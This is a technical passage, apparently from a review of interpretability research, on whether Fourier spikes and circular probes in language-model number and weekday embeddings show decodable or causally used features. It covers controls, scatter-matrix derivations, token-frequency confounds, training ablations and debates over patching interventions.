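The planted circle is a positive control. The other five guard against false circles, while this one shows whether the procedure would find a real circle if there were one. Choose a period that the embeddings don't seem to contain, such as 7 for numbers, and two random perpendicular directions u and v of length 1. Then add

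a·(u cos 2πn/7 + v sin 2πn/7)

to the vector of each number n, and run the whole procedure again for several values of the radius a. If it misses a planted circle as large as the one you are looking for, a negative result on the original vectors means little.

A planted circle can be small and still be detected. Suppose a circle for the last digit is planted in vectors with 4,096 coordinates of independent, equally strong noise, and a least-squares probe is trained on 900 of them. The probe predicts about 93% of held-out digits correctly when the circle's radius is a tenth of the vectors' typical length, about 55% at a twentieth, and about 18% at a fiftieth. Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so the radius needed for detection has to be determined from the actual vectors. Engels and colleagues also tested their search method on artificial data, and it found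 the multi-dimensional features they had planted.

Truong uses a more careful kind of shuffling. The task was to match small networks that would react alike to a change in training. Using fifteen measurements taken during training seemed to improve the matching by 16.1% over simpler measures such as the loss. Truong then shuffled only the part of the measurements that the simpler measures couldn't predict. In 30% of these placebo runs, the improvement was at least as large as the original one. As a positive control, Truong injected artificial signals of known strength to check that the test could detect a real effect.

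The same method works for number embeddings. It involves fitting a smooth trend along the number line, shuffling the residuals among the numbers, adding the trend back and refitting the probe. The shuffled embeddings still contain each number's approximate size, so any accuracy the probe still has on the hundreds digit comes from size rather than a circle.

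## Why a Fourier spike does not guarantee decodable residue classes

Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on the same ten billion tokens of web text. The LSTM's number embeddings had more power at the harmonics of 10 than the transformer's, yet a residue classifier predicted the last digit from them no better than chance. This can happen because the power depends only on the average vector of each residue class, while a probe's accuracy also depends on how the vectors spread around those averages.

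### Harmonic power and class means

Suppose T divides N, so the numbers 0 to N − 1 fall into T residue classes of N/T members each. Write μ_r for the mean vector of class r and μ for the mean of all N vectors. The total power at the harmonics of T, leaving out frequency zero, is

Φ_T = ‖F(1/T)‖² + ‖F(2/T)‖² + … + ‖F((T−1)/T)‖².

Two matrices describe the spread of the vectors. The between-class scatter S_B measures how far the class means lie from the overall mean, and the within-class scatter S_W measures how far the vectors lie from their own class mean:

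S_B = (1/T) Σ_r (μ_r − μ)(μ_r − μ)ᵀ

S_W = (1/N) Σ_r Σ_{n in class r} (e(n) − μ_r)(e(n) − μ_r)ᵀ.

The trace of each matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the corresponding variance added up over all coordinates.

The power and the between-class scatter are directly linked. At frequency ℓ/T, the factor exp(−2πiℓn/T) has the same value for every member of a residue class. The sum over a class is therefore N/T times its mean, and

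F(ℓ/T) = (√N/T) Σ_r μ_r exp(−2πiℓr/T).

This is a Fourier transform of the T class means, and such a transform preserves total squared length up to a constant factor. Adding up the power for ℓ = 0 to T − 1 gives (N/T) Σ_r ‖μ_r‖². The term for ℓ = 0 is N‖μ‖², and subtracting it leaves

Φ_T = N · ((1/T) Σ_r ‖μ_r‖² − ‖μ‖²) = N · trace(S_B).

So the trace of the between-class scatter equals Φ_T/N. (A remark in the paper's main text puts N on the wrong side of the equation, but the lemma in its appendix is correct.) The power at the remaining frequencies, divided by N, is the trace of the within-class scatter S_W. The spectrum therefore shows how much variance lies between classes and how much lies within them, but not in which directions.

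### What zero power rules out

Fu and colleagues state in part (i) of their theorem that no linear probe can classify n mod T above chance if Φ_T = 0. Zero power means that all the class means are equal, and the conclusion then follows for most fitted probes. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing information from embeddings, proves that class means are equal exactly when, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant one. With a convex loss, replacing every vector by its class mean can't raise a linear predictor's expected loss. If the means are equal, this replacement makes all the vectors identical, so a constant predictor does at least as well.

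Accuracy, however, is not a convex loss. Suppose the embedding has a single coordinate that repeats the values −1, 0, 1, 0, starting at n = 0. Even numbers alternate between −1 and 1, and odd numbers are always 0, so both classes have mean 0 and Φ_2 = 0. All the power is at period 4. Yet the rule "even if the value is above 0.5, otherwise odd" is 75% accurate, because it classifies every odd number and half of the even numbers correctly.

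Part (i) therefore does not hold for every linear rule, though it does hold for a probe fitted to the full set of numbers by least squares or logistic regression. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the means are equal, a linear probe fitted to the optimum of a strictly convex loss gives every example the same score. This result does not cover support vector machines, whose hinge loss is convex but not strictly convex. On the values above, the score 0.5x − 0.25 has the same hinge loss as a constant score of zero, but it reaches 75% accuracy.

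A network may still be able to use the information when the means are equal. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that the labels a softmax classifier assigns can reveal a property even when no log-linear probe can predict it from the vectors. In the example, a softmax classifier with three classes can split the line into low, middle and high, where everything in the middle is odd and everything else is even.

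When the residue classes have equal means, a fitted probe can score below chance on held-out numbers. If the training members of a class happen to lie slightly to one side of the common mean, its held-out members must on average lie to the other side, so the probe learns the wrong direction for them.

Real embeddings never have exactly zero power at a given period, and a small amount may be enough for a fitted probe, which needs some difference between the class means but not a visible spike. For example, suppose one coordinate equals 100n and another equals 0.001 for even n and −0.001 for odd n. The spectrum shows no peak at period 2 because the first coordinate contributes far more power, but an unpenalised linear probe can recover parity perfectly from the second.

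### The same power with separate or overlapping classes

Part (ii) says that a large Φ_T guarantees nothing. For any period T, any amount of power and any margin ε above zero, there are embeddings with more than that power on which no linear classifier exceeds an accuracy of 1/T + ε. The proof uses embeddings with a single coordinate,

e(n) = A·(n mod T) + B·⌊n/T⌋,

where ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. For T = 10, this is A times the last digit plus B times the number without its last digit. For 583 it gives 3A + 58B.

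The second term has the same average in every class, so B does not affect the between-class scatter. With A = 5 and N = 1,000, S_B is 25 · 99/12 = 206.25, and Φ_10 is 206,250 for every B. The within-class scatter grows with B².

With B = 0.03, members of the same class are at most 2.97 apart, while neighbouring classes start 5 apart. The ten classes therefore don't overlap on the line, so a linear classifier classifies every digit correctly.

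With B = 50, the numbers lie along the line in order, and their last digits cycle from 0 to 9 a hundred times. A linear classifier with ten classes can divide the line into at most ten intervals, because each class's score is a linear function of position and can be highest on only one interval. The classifier predicts a single digit in each interval, so it gets one number right in every complete run of ten, and each of the nine cuts can add at most one more correct answer. Its accuracy is therefore at most (100 + 9)/1,000, or 10.9%, even on the numbers used for training.

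That second case has a catch. With A = 5 and B = 50, the formula reduces to e(n) = 5n, an ordinary number line. Its power at the harmonics of 10 is as large as before, but the frequencies in between have just as much, so its spectrum has no peak at period 10. In this construction, the power at frequency 1/10 is about (50/B)² times the power at neighbouring frequencies. Other values of B show that a real peak can also come with poor accuracy:

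| B | Φ_10 | Power at 1/10 relative to its neighbours | S_B/S_W | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 206,250 | 2.8 million | 275 | 100% |
| 1 | 206,250 | 2,500 | 0.25 | 14.5% |
| 31 | 206,250 | 2.6 | 0.0003 | at most 11.0% |
| 50 | 206,250 | 1 | 0.0001 | 10.9% |

The second row is the most convincing counterexample. Its peak is 2,500 times as high as the surrounding spectrum, but accuracy is only 14.5%. The thousand numbers share 145 distinct values, and each value occurs at most once per class, so even a nonlinear rule couldn't do better. With 10,000 numbers, the peak would be as prominent, but the limit would fall to 10.45%. The third row is the case that Fu and colleagues plot, although their proof applies only when B is above 45.

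The construction works only if both terms lie along the same line. The project page by Fu and colleagues describes A and B as vectors on independent axes. In that case, a probe could read the digit from the first axis and ignore the second, however large B was. Residue classes become unreadable despite a strong spike only if the spread within classes covers the directions in which the class means differ.

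### The Fisher ratio and the condition number

For a direction v, the ratio of between-class to within-class variance is vᵀS_Bv / vᵀS_Wv. Its largest value over all directions is the largest eigenvalue of S_W⁻¹S_B, a quantity from Fisher's linear discriminant analysis. Fu and colleagues prove that it lies between two limits:

Φ_T / (N(T − 1)·λ_max) ≤ largest Fisher ratio ≤ Φ_T / (N·λ_min),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of S_W, its variances along its most and least variable directions. The upper limit is T − 1 times the condition number λ_max/λ_min as large as the lower one. If the condition number is high, the power alone leaves the Fisher ratio almost undetermined.

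Suppose two coordinates have within-class variances of 100 and 0.01, and a parity signal adds 1 to one of them for even numbers and subtracts 1 for odd numbers. If the signal is in the high-variance coordinate, the Fisher ratio is 0.01, and with normally distributed noise the best linear classifier reaches only 54% accuracy. If it is in the low-variance coordinate, the ratio is 100 and accuracy is almost perfect. These ratios are the lower and upper limits for a signal of this size with these variances. The total within-class variance, the total between-class variance and the condition number (10,000) are the same in both cases.

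A high condition number therefore shows only that a signal could be buried. A low one doesn't guarantee that the residue classes can be decoded, since a single coordinate always has a condition number of 1, whether accuracy is 100% or 10.9%. The Fisher ratio is more useful to report, preferably with all T − 1 eigenvalues. A large first eigenvalue may reflect parity alone, which would give only 20% accuracy on the last digit. A clean, evenly spaced ring with equal noise in all directions would have two equally large eigenvalues.

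Computing these quantities takes care when there are about as many dimensions as numbers. The models in this study have 1,024 coordinates for 1,000 number tokens, and for T = 10 the within-class scatter matrix has rank at most 990. Its smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero, and its condition number is infinite unless the vectors are first projected onto fewer dimensions or the matrix is regularised. Either step affects the condition number, so it is comparable only between models treated the same way. With so many coordinates, the overlap between classes also appears only on held-out numbers.

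### Token frequency as a source of spikes

Fu and colleagues found the same spikes without any model. They represented each number from 0 to 999 by how often it occurs in the training text and applied the Fourier transform to that sequence. The transform had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, but a linear probe on the occurrence frequencies performed at chance for every modulus they tested.

The spikes arise because people prefer round numbers, which they often use as rough estimates. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.7 million occurrences of numbers in the British National Corpus. Round numbers were more frequent than other numbers of similar size, and small numbers were more frequent than large ones.

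If multiples of 10 occur more often than other numbers, the counts have Fourier power at all the harmonics of period 10, as does a coordinate that flags round numbers. A smaller excess at 5, 15, 25 and so on strengthens some harmonics and weakens others. If the counts for numbers ending in 0 are 3 units above the rest and those for numbers ending in 5 are 1 unit above, the power is proportional to (3 + 1)² = 16 at periods 5 and 2.5, and to (3 − 1)² = 4 at periods 10, 3⅓ and 2.

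A number's frequency is a poor guide to its last digit for two reasons. First, frequency falls as numbers grow, so 120 is typically more common than 123 but less common than 7, and the classes overlap along the frequency axis much as they do in the construction above. Second, even a perfect detector of multiples of 10 would have to guess among the other nine digits, which limits its accuracy to 20%.

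The way language models compute probabilities directly favors storing token frequency in their embeddings. In the last step, a model multiplies its final hidden state h by an output vector E_w for each token w, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(E_w·h). *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (Cho, Sakai and colleagues, 2024) derives from this that the logarithm of a token's average probability is approximately a linear function of E_w. In GPT-2, the fit over the vocabulary has an adjusted R² of 0.89, compared with 0.001 for random vectors. The frequency pattern appears very early in training, before the parameters clearly begin to converge.

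If some weight vector a recovers log frequency as a·e(n) plus a constant, the embeddings must inherit its waves. Write L(ν) for the Fourier transform of the log frequencies. For every frequency ν except zero, L(ν) = a·F(ν), and therefore

‖F(ν)‖² ≥ |L(ν)|²/‖a‖².

A strong wave in the log frequencies thus sets a minimum for the embeddings' power at the same period.

GPT-2 and all the models in Fu and colleagues' controlled runs use weight tying, meaning that one table serves as both the input embeddings and the output vectors. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compares tied and untied tables in OLMo-1B after 20 billion training tokens. The tied table closely resembled the untied output table, and vector length varied with token frequency in both. The untied input embeddings had barely changed in length during training. Frequency may therefore affect spectra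 from tied models more strongly, although Cho and colleagues also found a frequency effect in the untied input embeddings of Pythia-2.8B and GPT-J, with adjusted R² values of 0.81 and 0.66.

A direction that encodes how often each number occurs could also explain uneven scatter within classes. Frequency rises at round numbers, which separates the classes, but it also declines from small numbers to large ones, which spreads out the members of each class. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) reports that removing the frequency direction from a model's embedding table spreads the vectors more evenly over all directions. In *FoNE*, which proposes building Fourier features into number embeddings, Zhou, Fu and colleagues go further and say that ordinary number embeddings mainly reflect frequency. Probes can still score well on such embeddings, because a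 small part of the variance can be enough to decode a digit.

To check a spike, you can compute the spectrum of the log token frequencies as a null baseline, then remove from the embeddings the direction that best predicts log token frequency and repeat the transform. If the spike disappears, it was probably due to token frequency. A spike that remains could still come from a nonlinear effect of token frequency, so you need a probe to test whether the residue classes are decodable.

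### The controlled training runs

The main experiment compares a transformer with a 12-layer LSTM and two recent linear recurrent networks, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. All four used the Llama 3 tokeniser and trained on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Fu and colleagues also fitted two classical kinds of word embedding, word2vec and PPMI, to the same text. PPMI is based on how often words occur together. Every system had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The table gives Cohen's kappa for the last digit, multiplied by 100. AdamW and Muon are training algorithms.

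| System | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not trained | near 0 |

Word2vec reached 29.3 and PPMI 27.1. Changing the optimiser shifted kappa by up to 13 points but left the spectrum nearly the same, so the mismatch between kappa and the spectrum doesn't depend on comparing unlike architectures.

The LSTM had more Fourier power than the transformer at T = 10, but its largest Fisher ratio was two orders of magnitude lower. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the token frequencies, and Fu and colleagues suggest that its number embeddings capture little beyond those token frequencies.

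With residual connections, each LSTM layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. This change lowered the condition number of the within-class scatter from 8,569 to 1,048 and raised kappa from chance to 85 for parity and 39 for the last digit, still well short of the transformer's 96 and 85. Reducing the plain LSTM from 12 layers to 4 had no effect.

The plain LSTM's smaller size doesn't explain its failure, because adding residual connections fixed the problem and needn't add any parameters. The plain LSTM had 101 million parameters outside the embedding table, compared with 185 to 189 million in the other models. The fix also shows that recurrence isn't the obstacle, as do the scores of the two linear recurrent networks. Fu and colleagues call the failure architectural, but the plain LSTM may have learned the text less well. Comparing the models at equal prediction loss would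 distinguish between these explanations.

The transformer's kappa was 63.5 for the remainder modulo 5, lower than for the last digit, even though the last digit determines that remainder. The linear probe got 71% of the remainders right, while reducing the T = 10 probe's answers modulo 5 would get at least 87% right. The T = 5 probe probably does worse for the same reason that a parity probe can fail on a ring of ten digits: the T = 5 probe has to group 2 with 7, which lie on opposite sides of the ring.

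Comparing different models shows that a Fourier spike is not a reliable sign of decodable residue classes. Following one model over time would have suggested otherwise, because Fourier power and probe accuracy rose together during the transformer's training. Both increased gradually at periods 2, 5 and 10, without the sudden jump known from grokking.

### What the text has to contain

To find out what makes the classes separable, Fu and colleagues trained the same transformer on altered versions of the data, or with limits on which tokens could influence one another.

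| Condition | What the model loses | Kappa, last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | most interaction between numbers | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | long context | 72.0 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | nearly all interaction between numbers | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | all but nearby context | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | all but very close context | 47.3 |
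| One number per segment | all interaction between numbers | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | everything but the adjacent token | 40.3 |
| Swapped numbers | the link between numbers and their text | 28.8 |
| Unigram replacement | all co-occurrence involving numbers | chance |

Unigram replacement swaps every number token for a random draw from the overall distribution of number tokens. This preserves how often each number appears but removes any relationship between a number and the text around it. The spikes persisted, but kappa fell to chance. This is the best evidence that frequency alone can produce the spikes.

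Swapping numbers is a gentler change that replaces the numbers in a text with a run of consecutive number tokens from other documents. Each number keeps realistic numbers around it but appears among unrelated words. The remaining kappa of 28.8 must come from patterns among the numbers.

When each segment contains only one number, the model can learn only from the surrounding words, yet it still reaches 45.0 for the last digit and 85.9 for parity. Even windows of two tokens give 40.3. English has local cues that depend on the last digit, such as the ending "st", which follows 21 and 31 but not 22 or 23. Such cues could work in a window of two tokens, but whether the models rely on these endings is an open question.

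Neither source of information accounts for the full score. The two are also hard to separate cleanly, because splitting a text into segments with one number each also removes distant words. The ranking of the conditions is therefore more informative than the exact differences between them.

### Models trained on addition

Fu and colleagues also trained 300M-parameter transformers from scratch on addition alone. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits and could span three tokens. In the other, both numbers and their sum were at most 999, so each was a single token.

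The nine-digit models developed sharp spikes and near-perfect kappa for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 under both optimisers. In the three-digit models, the spectra varied with the optimiser and the random seed, and kappa stayed near chance. The circular probes described earlier used embeddings from these models, and their accuracy on held-out last digits was 84% for a nine-digit model and 11% for a three-digit model.

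The proposed explanation is that splitting a number into tokens forces the model to do modular arithmetic. In 123456 + 654890, the last tokens are 456 and 890. They add to 1,346, so the model has to output 346 and carry 1. Each output token is a sum modulo 1,000, with a possible carry. When the numbers and their sum each fit into one token, no sum wraps around, so arithmetic modulo 1,000 and arithmetic modulo 1,111 give the same answers.

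A further comparison used six-digit addition with two tokenisers. The usual spikes and decodable remainders appeared when the tokeniser split numbers into three-digit tokens, but not when it encoded most numbers as single tokens. This supports the explanation. However, the second tokeniser has a token for nearly every six-digit number, so training includes far fewer examples of each token, which could also contribute to the difference.

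The paper's argument for why period 10 in particular should emerge has a gap. The paper claims that the model needs high power at the harmonics of 1,000 to tell the output tokens apart, and that this implies power at every period that divides 1,000. But with 1,000 numbers, every nonzero frequency is a harmonic of 1,000, so Φ_1000 is the total variance of the embeddings times N. All of that variance could lie at frequencies unrelated to period 10.

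Addition in the base-16 run also wraps around within each token, so the argument would predict decodable remainders modulo 2, 4, 8 and 16. Probing showed none, unlike in bases 10 and 15. Fu and colleagues explain the difference by the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets a remainder modulo 10 or 15 be split into two smaller ones, but not a remainder modulo 16. Three bases are little evidence for a general rule. A straightforward test would be to check whether probes succeed in bases 12 and 14 and fail in bases 8 and 9, as this explanation predicts.

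### Finetuning and use

Fu and colleagues also use finetuning (training a model further on a new task) to relate number embeddings to performance on downstream tasks. This comparison can show whether models with decodable residue classes learn a task better than models without them, but not whether the classes are the reason. The architecture or training data that made the classes separable may have improved the model in other ways. Finetuning also changes the weights, so the model may learn a new encoding for the task instead of using the one the probe found.

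A model can add correctly even if a linear probe can't read the last digit from its embeddings. Among the three-digit models trained with AdamW, one first memorised its training sums and then, after about 1.6 to 2 billion tokens, began to solve new ones. Another, trained from a different seed, never generalised. Kappa stayed near chance for all the remainders tested, even in the model that had learned to add.

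## Testing by intervention whether the model uses the circle

A probe may be able to decode a circle that the model does not use to produce its answers, so an intervention is needed to show whether the model uses it.

### Properties that a task does not need

Probing was widely used between 2016 and 2019 and, according to Barez and colleagues, revealed many kinds of information in model activations. In 2020, two groups tested whether high probe accuracy also meant that a model needed the information.

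Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help. They also trained the same networks on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then probed the sentence vectors for tense, where guessing gives 50%. In one network, the probe reached 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training. Across all four networks, the gap was never more than two points.

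Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 64% but was again about the same for both versions of the task.

In an artificial task, networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and half of the strings contained a "c" at a random later position. The "c" was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it in the networks' vectors well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors retained less information about the "c" and did the task equally well. Large vectors can apparently retain features of the input that the task doesn't require.

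### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) directly tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, uses a given property encoded in its vectors. They trained a linear classifier for the property, projected the vectors onto the directions that the classifier ignores, and repeated this until a new classifier did hardly better than always choosing the most common label. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer, which had an accuracy of about 94% on the original vectors.

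| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | Same number of random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could tell fairly well whether a word began a phrase, but removing that information did no harm. The last column matters because BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, and removing 585 of them does a lot of damage regardless of what they encode.

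As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed labels back as extra inputs and retrained the final layer. Accuracy recovered for most properties, so losing those labels could explain the drop in accuracy. For grammatical dependencies it recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that the procedure had removed other information too.

The result for phrases applies only to the last layer and to unmasked words, so it doesn't show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries. When the word was masked, removing phrase starts lowered prediction accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for removing random directions. The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and in some cases later layers recovered the property.

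### Four ways to move a point on the circle

Suppose a circular probe with weights W has the outputs z = (c, s) for a hidden state x, and we want the outputs z′ instead. The smallest change to x that achieves this is

x′ = x + D(z′ − z), with D = W(WᵀW)⁻¹,

where D is the pseudoinverse of Wᵀ. Adding W(z′ − z) would not work in general, because the size of the change would depend on the size of the weights. If the cosine and sine weights are not perpendicular, a step along one would also change the other output. The factor (WᵀW)⁻¹ corrects for both.

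The main interventions differ only in the choice of z′. The last column gives the expected result for the prompt "Two days from Monday is" if the model uses the circle.

| Intervention | New output z′ | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | the average output | the answer no longer depends on "Monday" |
| Set an angle | Thursday's point | Saturday |
| Rotate | z turned by three steps | Saturday; other starting days also shift by three |
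| Patch | the output from a run with "Thursday" | Saturday |

Removing the circle's plane gives the weakest evidence, because almost any damage to the hidden state lowers accuracy. Removal also moves every weekday to the centre of the circle, where hidden states may never lie in ordinary runs. It leaves the harmonics in place too. For last digits, removing the plane of the period-10 wave can leave seven of the nine directions that separate the classes.

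The other three interventions let us predict a specific wrong answer. If a damaged model picked one of the six other days at random, it would match the prediction only a sixth of the time. Setting an angle requires only a label, not a second run, and Levy and Geva flipped digits with this kind of change. Rotation preserves each example's radius and its small deviation from the ideal angle. Patching uses values that occur in the model, and it swaps the two hidden states' projections onto the plane, since DWᵀ is that projection.

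### Reading directions and writing directions

The weights that best read a feature from a vector usually differ from the direction in which the feature changes the vector. Suppose a vector's first coordinate is a parity signal, 1 or −1, plus noise, and its second coordinate is the same noise alone. The best probe has weights (1, −1), which cancel the noise and recover the signal exactly. But the signal affects only the first coordinate, so changing it moves the vector along (1, 0).

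To turn −1 into 1, the natural change is (2, 0), but the pseudoinverse adds (1, −1). Although this gives the right probe output, a later layer that uses only the first coordinate gets half the intended change, and the change to the second coordinate disturbs any layer that uses it for another purpose. The pseudoinverse therefore doesn't guarantee that the new vector resembles one the model would have produced.

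The writing directions are easy to compute. If S is the covariance matrix of the training vectors, they are the columns of

A = SW(WᵀSW)⁻¹,

and x + A(z′ − z) also gives exactly the outputs z′. In the example, A is (1, 0). For an unpenalised least-squares probe, regressing the vectors on the target points yields the same plane, which is the approach of the second stage of Modell's Manifold Probe. A and D are equal if the vectors vary equally in all directions, but real hidden states don't.

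Running the intervention with both the probe's weights and A takes little extra work. If only A has an effect, the weights probably include large components that cancel noise and that the rest of the model doesn't use.

### The weekday and month experiments

Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". They combined seven starting days with durations of one to seven days to make the 49 weekday prompts, and twelve starting months with twelve durations to make the 144 month prompts. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than every other day or month.

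| Model | Weekdays, of 49 | Months, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

Of Mistral's 18 wrong weekday answers, 13 were one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong month answers were one month too early. On plain prompts such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", neither of the two larger models achieved more than trivial accuracy, although the arithmetic is the same.

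GPT-2 performs at chance on both tasks even though its representations of weekdays and months lie on clear circles. It must have learned those circles for some other reason, or as a by-product of predicting text, and we could not determine which by intervening on these tasks.

#### The patching formula

The intervention replaces the hidden state at the weekday or month token. Let V hold the top five principal components as columns, and let P be the 2 × 5 matrix of the circular probe fitted to them. For a target day t′, the new hidden state is

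x′ = x̄ + VP⁺(circle(t′) − PVᵀx̄),

where x̄ is the average hidden state over all the prompts and P⁺ is the pseudoinverse of P. (The formula as printed subtracts x̄ itself inside the brackets, which has the wrong number of coordinates, so this is presumably the intended version.)

The original x does not appear on the right-hand side. The intervention sets everything outside the plane to its average value, so every prompt with the same target day gets the same vector. It does this because other parts of the hidden state may also encode the day, and would then conflict with the new angle if left unchanged. The experiment therefore tests sufficiency, meaning whether the plane alone can supply the day, and doesn't show how much the model relies on the plane when the other parts are intact.

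#### Results across layers

There were 49 × 6 = 294 interventions for weekdays and 144 × 11 = 1,584 for months. The measure was the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the target answer, so a negative value means that the target won. There were three comparisons:

- replacing the whole hidden state at that token with the one from a run with the target day
- replacing only its top five principal components
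- replacing the whole hidden state with the average over all the prompts.

In early layers of both Mistral and Llama, setting the angle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole hidden state. This is good evidence that the plane contains most of the information about the day that later layers use. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies this information to the last token of the prompt.

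Setting the angle usually worked better than replacing the five principal components, but this result is less informative than it looks because the methods also treat the rest of the hidden state differently. Replacing the components leaves the rest unchanged, including any other traces of the original day, while setting the angle averages those traces out.

The experiments also lack a comparison with a random plane and, more seriously, with circles that put the days in other orders. Suppose the seven days had unrelated one-hot vectors, and we fitted a circular probe with the days in a random order. Setting the angle to Thursday would then produce a vector with 0.43 in Thursday's coordinate, 0.32 in those of its two neighbours in the random order, and less in the rest. A model that read each day from its own coordinate would still answer as if the day were Thursday. A successful intervention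 therefore shows that the plane carries the identity of the day, but to conclude that the calendar order matters, we also need to show that other orders do worse.

The same caution applies to the grid of radii and angles from which Engels and colleagues concluded that the angle encodes the weekday. At Mistral's layer 5, they combined 21 radii between 0 and 2 with 100 angles, including angles between the weekdays, where early or late times of day might lie. But if the day vectors were unrelated, a probe fitted with the days in a random order would also divide the plane into sectors by angle, in that order.

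#### A plane found without labels

The plane from the sparse autoencoder largely avoids this objection, because it was found without day labels. At layer 8 of Mistral, the layer the plane came from, a probe inside the plane produced an average score difference of −2.01, which corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the target answer. The ordinary probe did slightly better, with −2.58, or about 13 to 1.

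Engels and colleagues then applied both layer-8 probes two layers earlier. The ordinary probe's average was now 0.029, so on average the model's output no longer favored the target. The sparse autoencoder's plane still reached −2.32. They took this as a sign that the autoencoder had found a truer, or at least more robust, feature.

The difference between reading and writing directions may explain this. The ordinary probe's weights depend partly on the other signals they have to cancel, and those signals change from layer to layer as the model adds to the hidden state, while the direction of the day's own contribution can stay the same. Computing A for the ordinary probe and repeating the test at layer 6 would check this.

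Engels and colleagues found another circle in Mistral's hidden states at the last token, in layer 25. They subtracted everything that a regression could predict from the starting day alone or the duration alone, and the top two components of the remainder formed a clear ring, ordered by the answer. They suggest that the model may compute the answer with trigonometry, as the small modular-addition networks do, but this remains a conjecture because they did not intervene on the ring.

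### Can patching create the effect it measures?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even a successful intervention can mislead, because patching may activate a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs. This can happen when one direction differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect later computation, while a second would affect the output but has the same value for both prompts. Patching along the sum of the two directions then changes the hidden state along the second because the prompts differ along the first.

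Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the number. If x = 1 and we patch in the value from a run with x = 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the run with x = 5, even though the patch didn't change the third unit.

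Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 with unfinished sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. If the sentence introduces Mary and John, then names John again as the giver, the right next word is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by optimising the effect of patching it, to look for the direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched in the hidden state after one layer and in the activations inside that layer's MLP, then removed the part of each direction that was disconnected from the output. In the table, the shift is the percentage by which the right name's lead over the wrong one fell, so a shift above 100% means the wrong name leads on average.

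| What they patched | Shift | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction inside the MLP lost most of its effect, while the direction in the hidden state kept nearly all of its effect. An MLP is especially vulnerable because its activations have many more dimensions than its output. In GPT-2, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 activation dimensions have no effect downstream.

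#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think such cases reflect how networks distribute information over many units. They argue that even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part, because the data can vary along directions that later layers ignore.

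Their example is the copying network, where the third unit plainly carries the number. Keeping only the connected part of that unit's direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives a patched output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct answer.

This calculation doesn't rescale the shortened vector. The test described by Makelov and colleagues patches along the whole line that the vector spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and the output is then 5 again. But the connected part of the misleading direction also gives 5, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. Without rescaling, the misleading direction does better than the correct one, with 2.6 against 1.8. The copying network is useful for explaining how a dormant pathway works, but not for checking whether the test detects one.

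Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of the answers, which they count as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that the measured shift can be large when the model's output barely changes. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the shift is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so three such shifts together would flip it. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work for any other pair.

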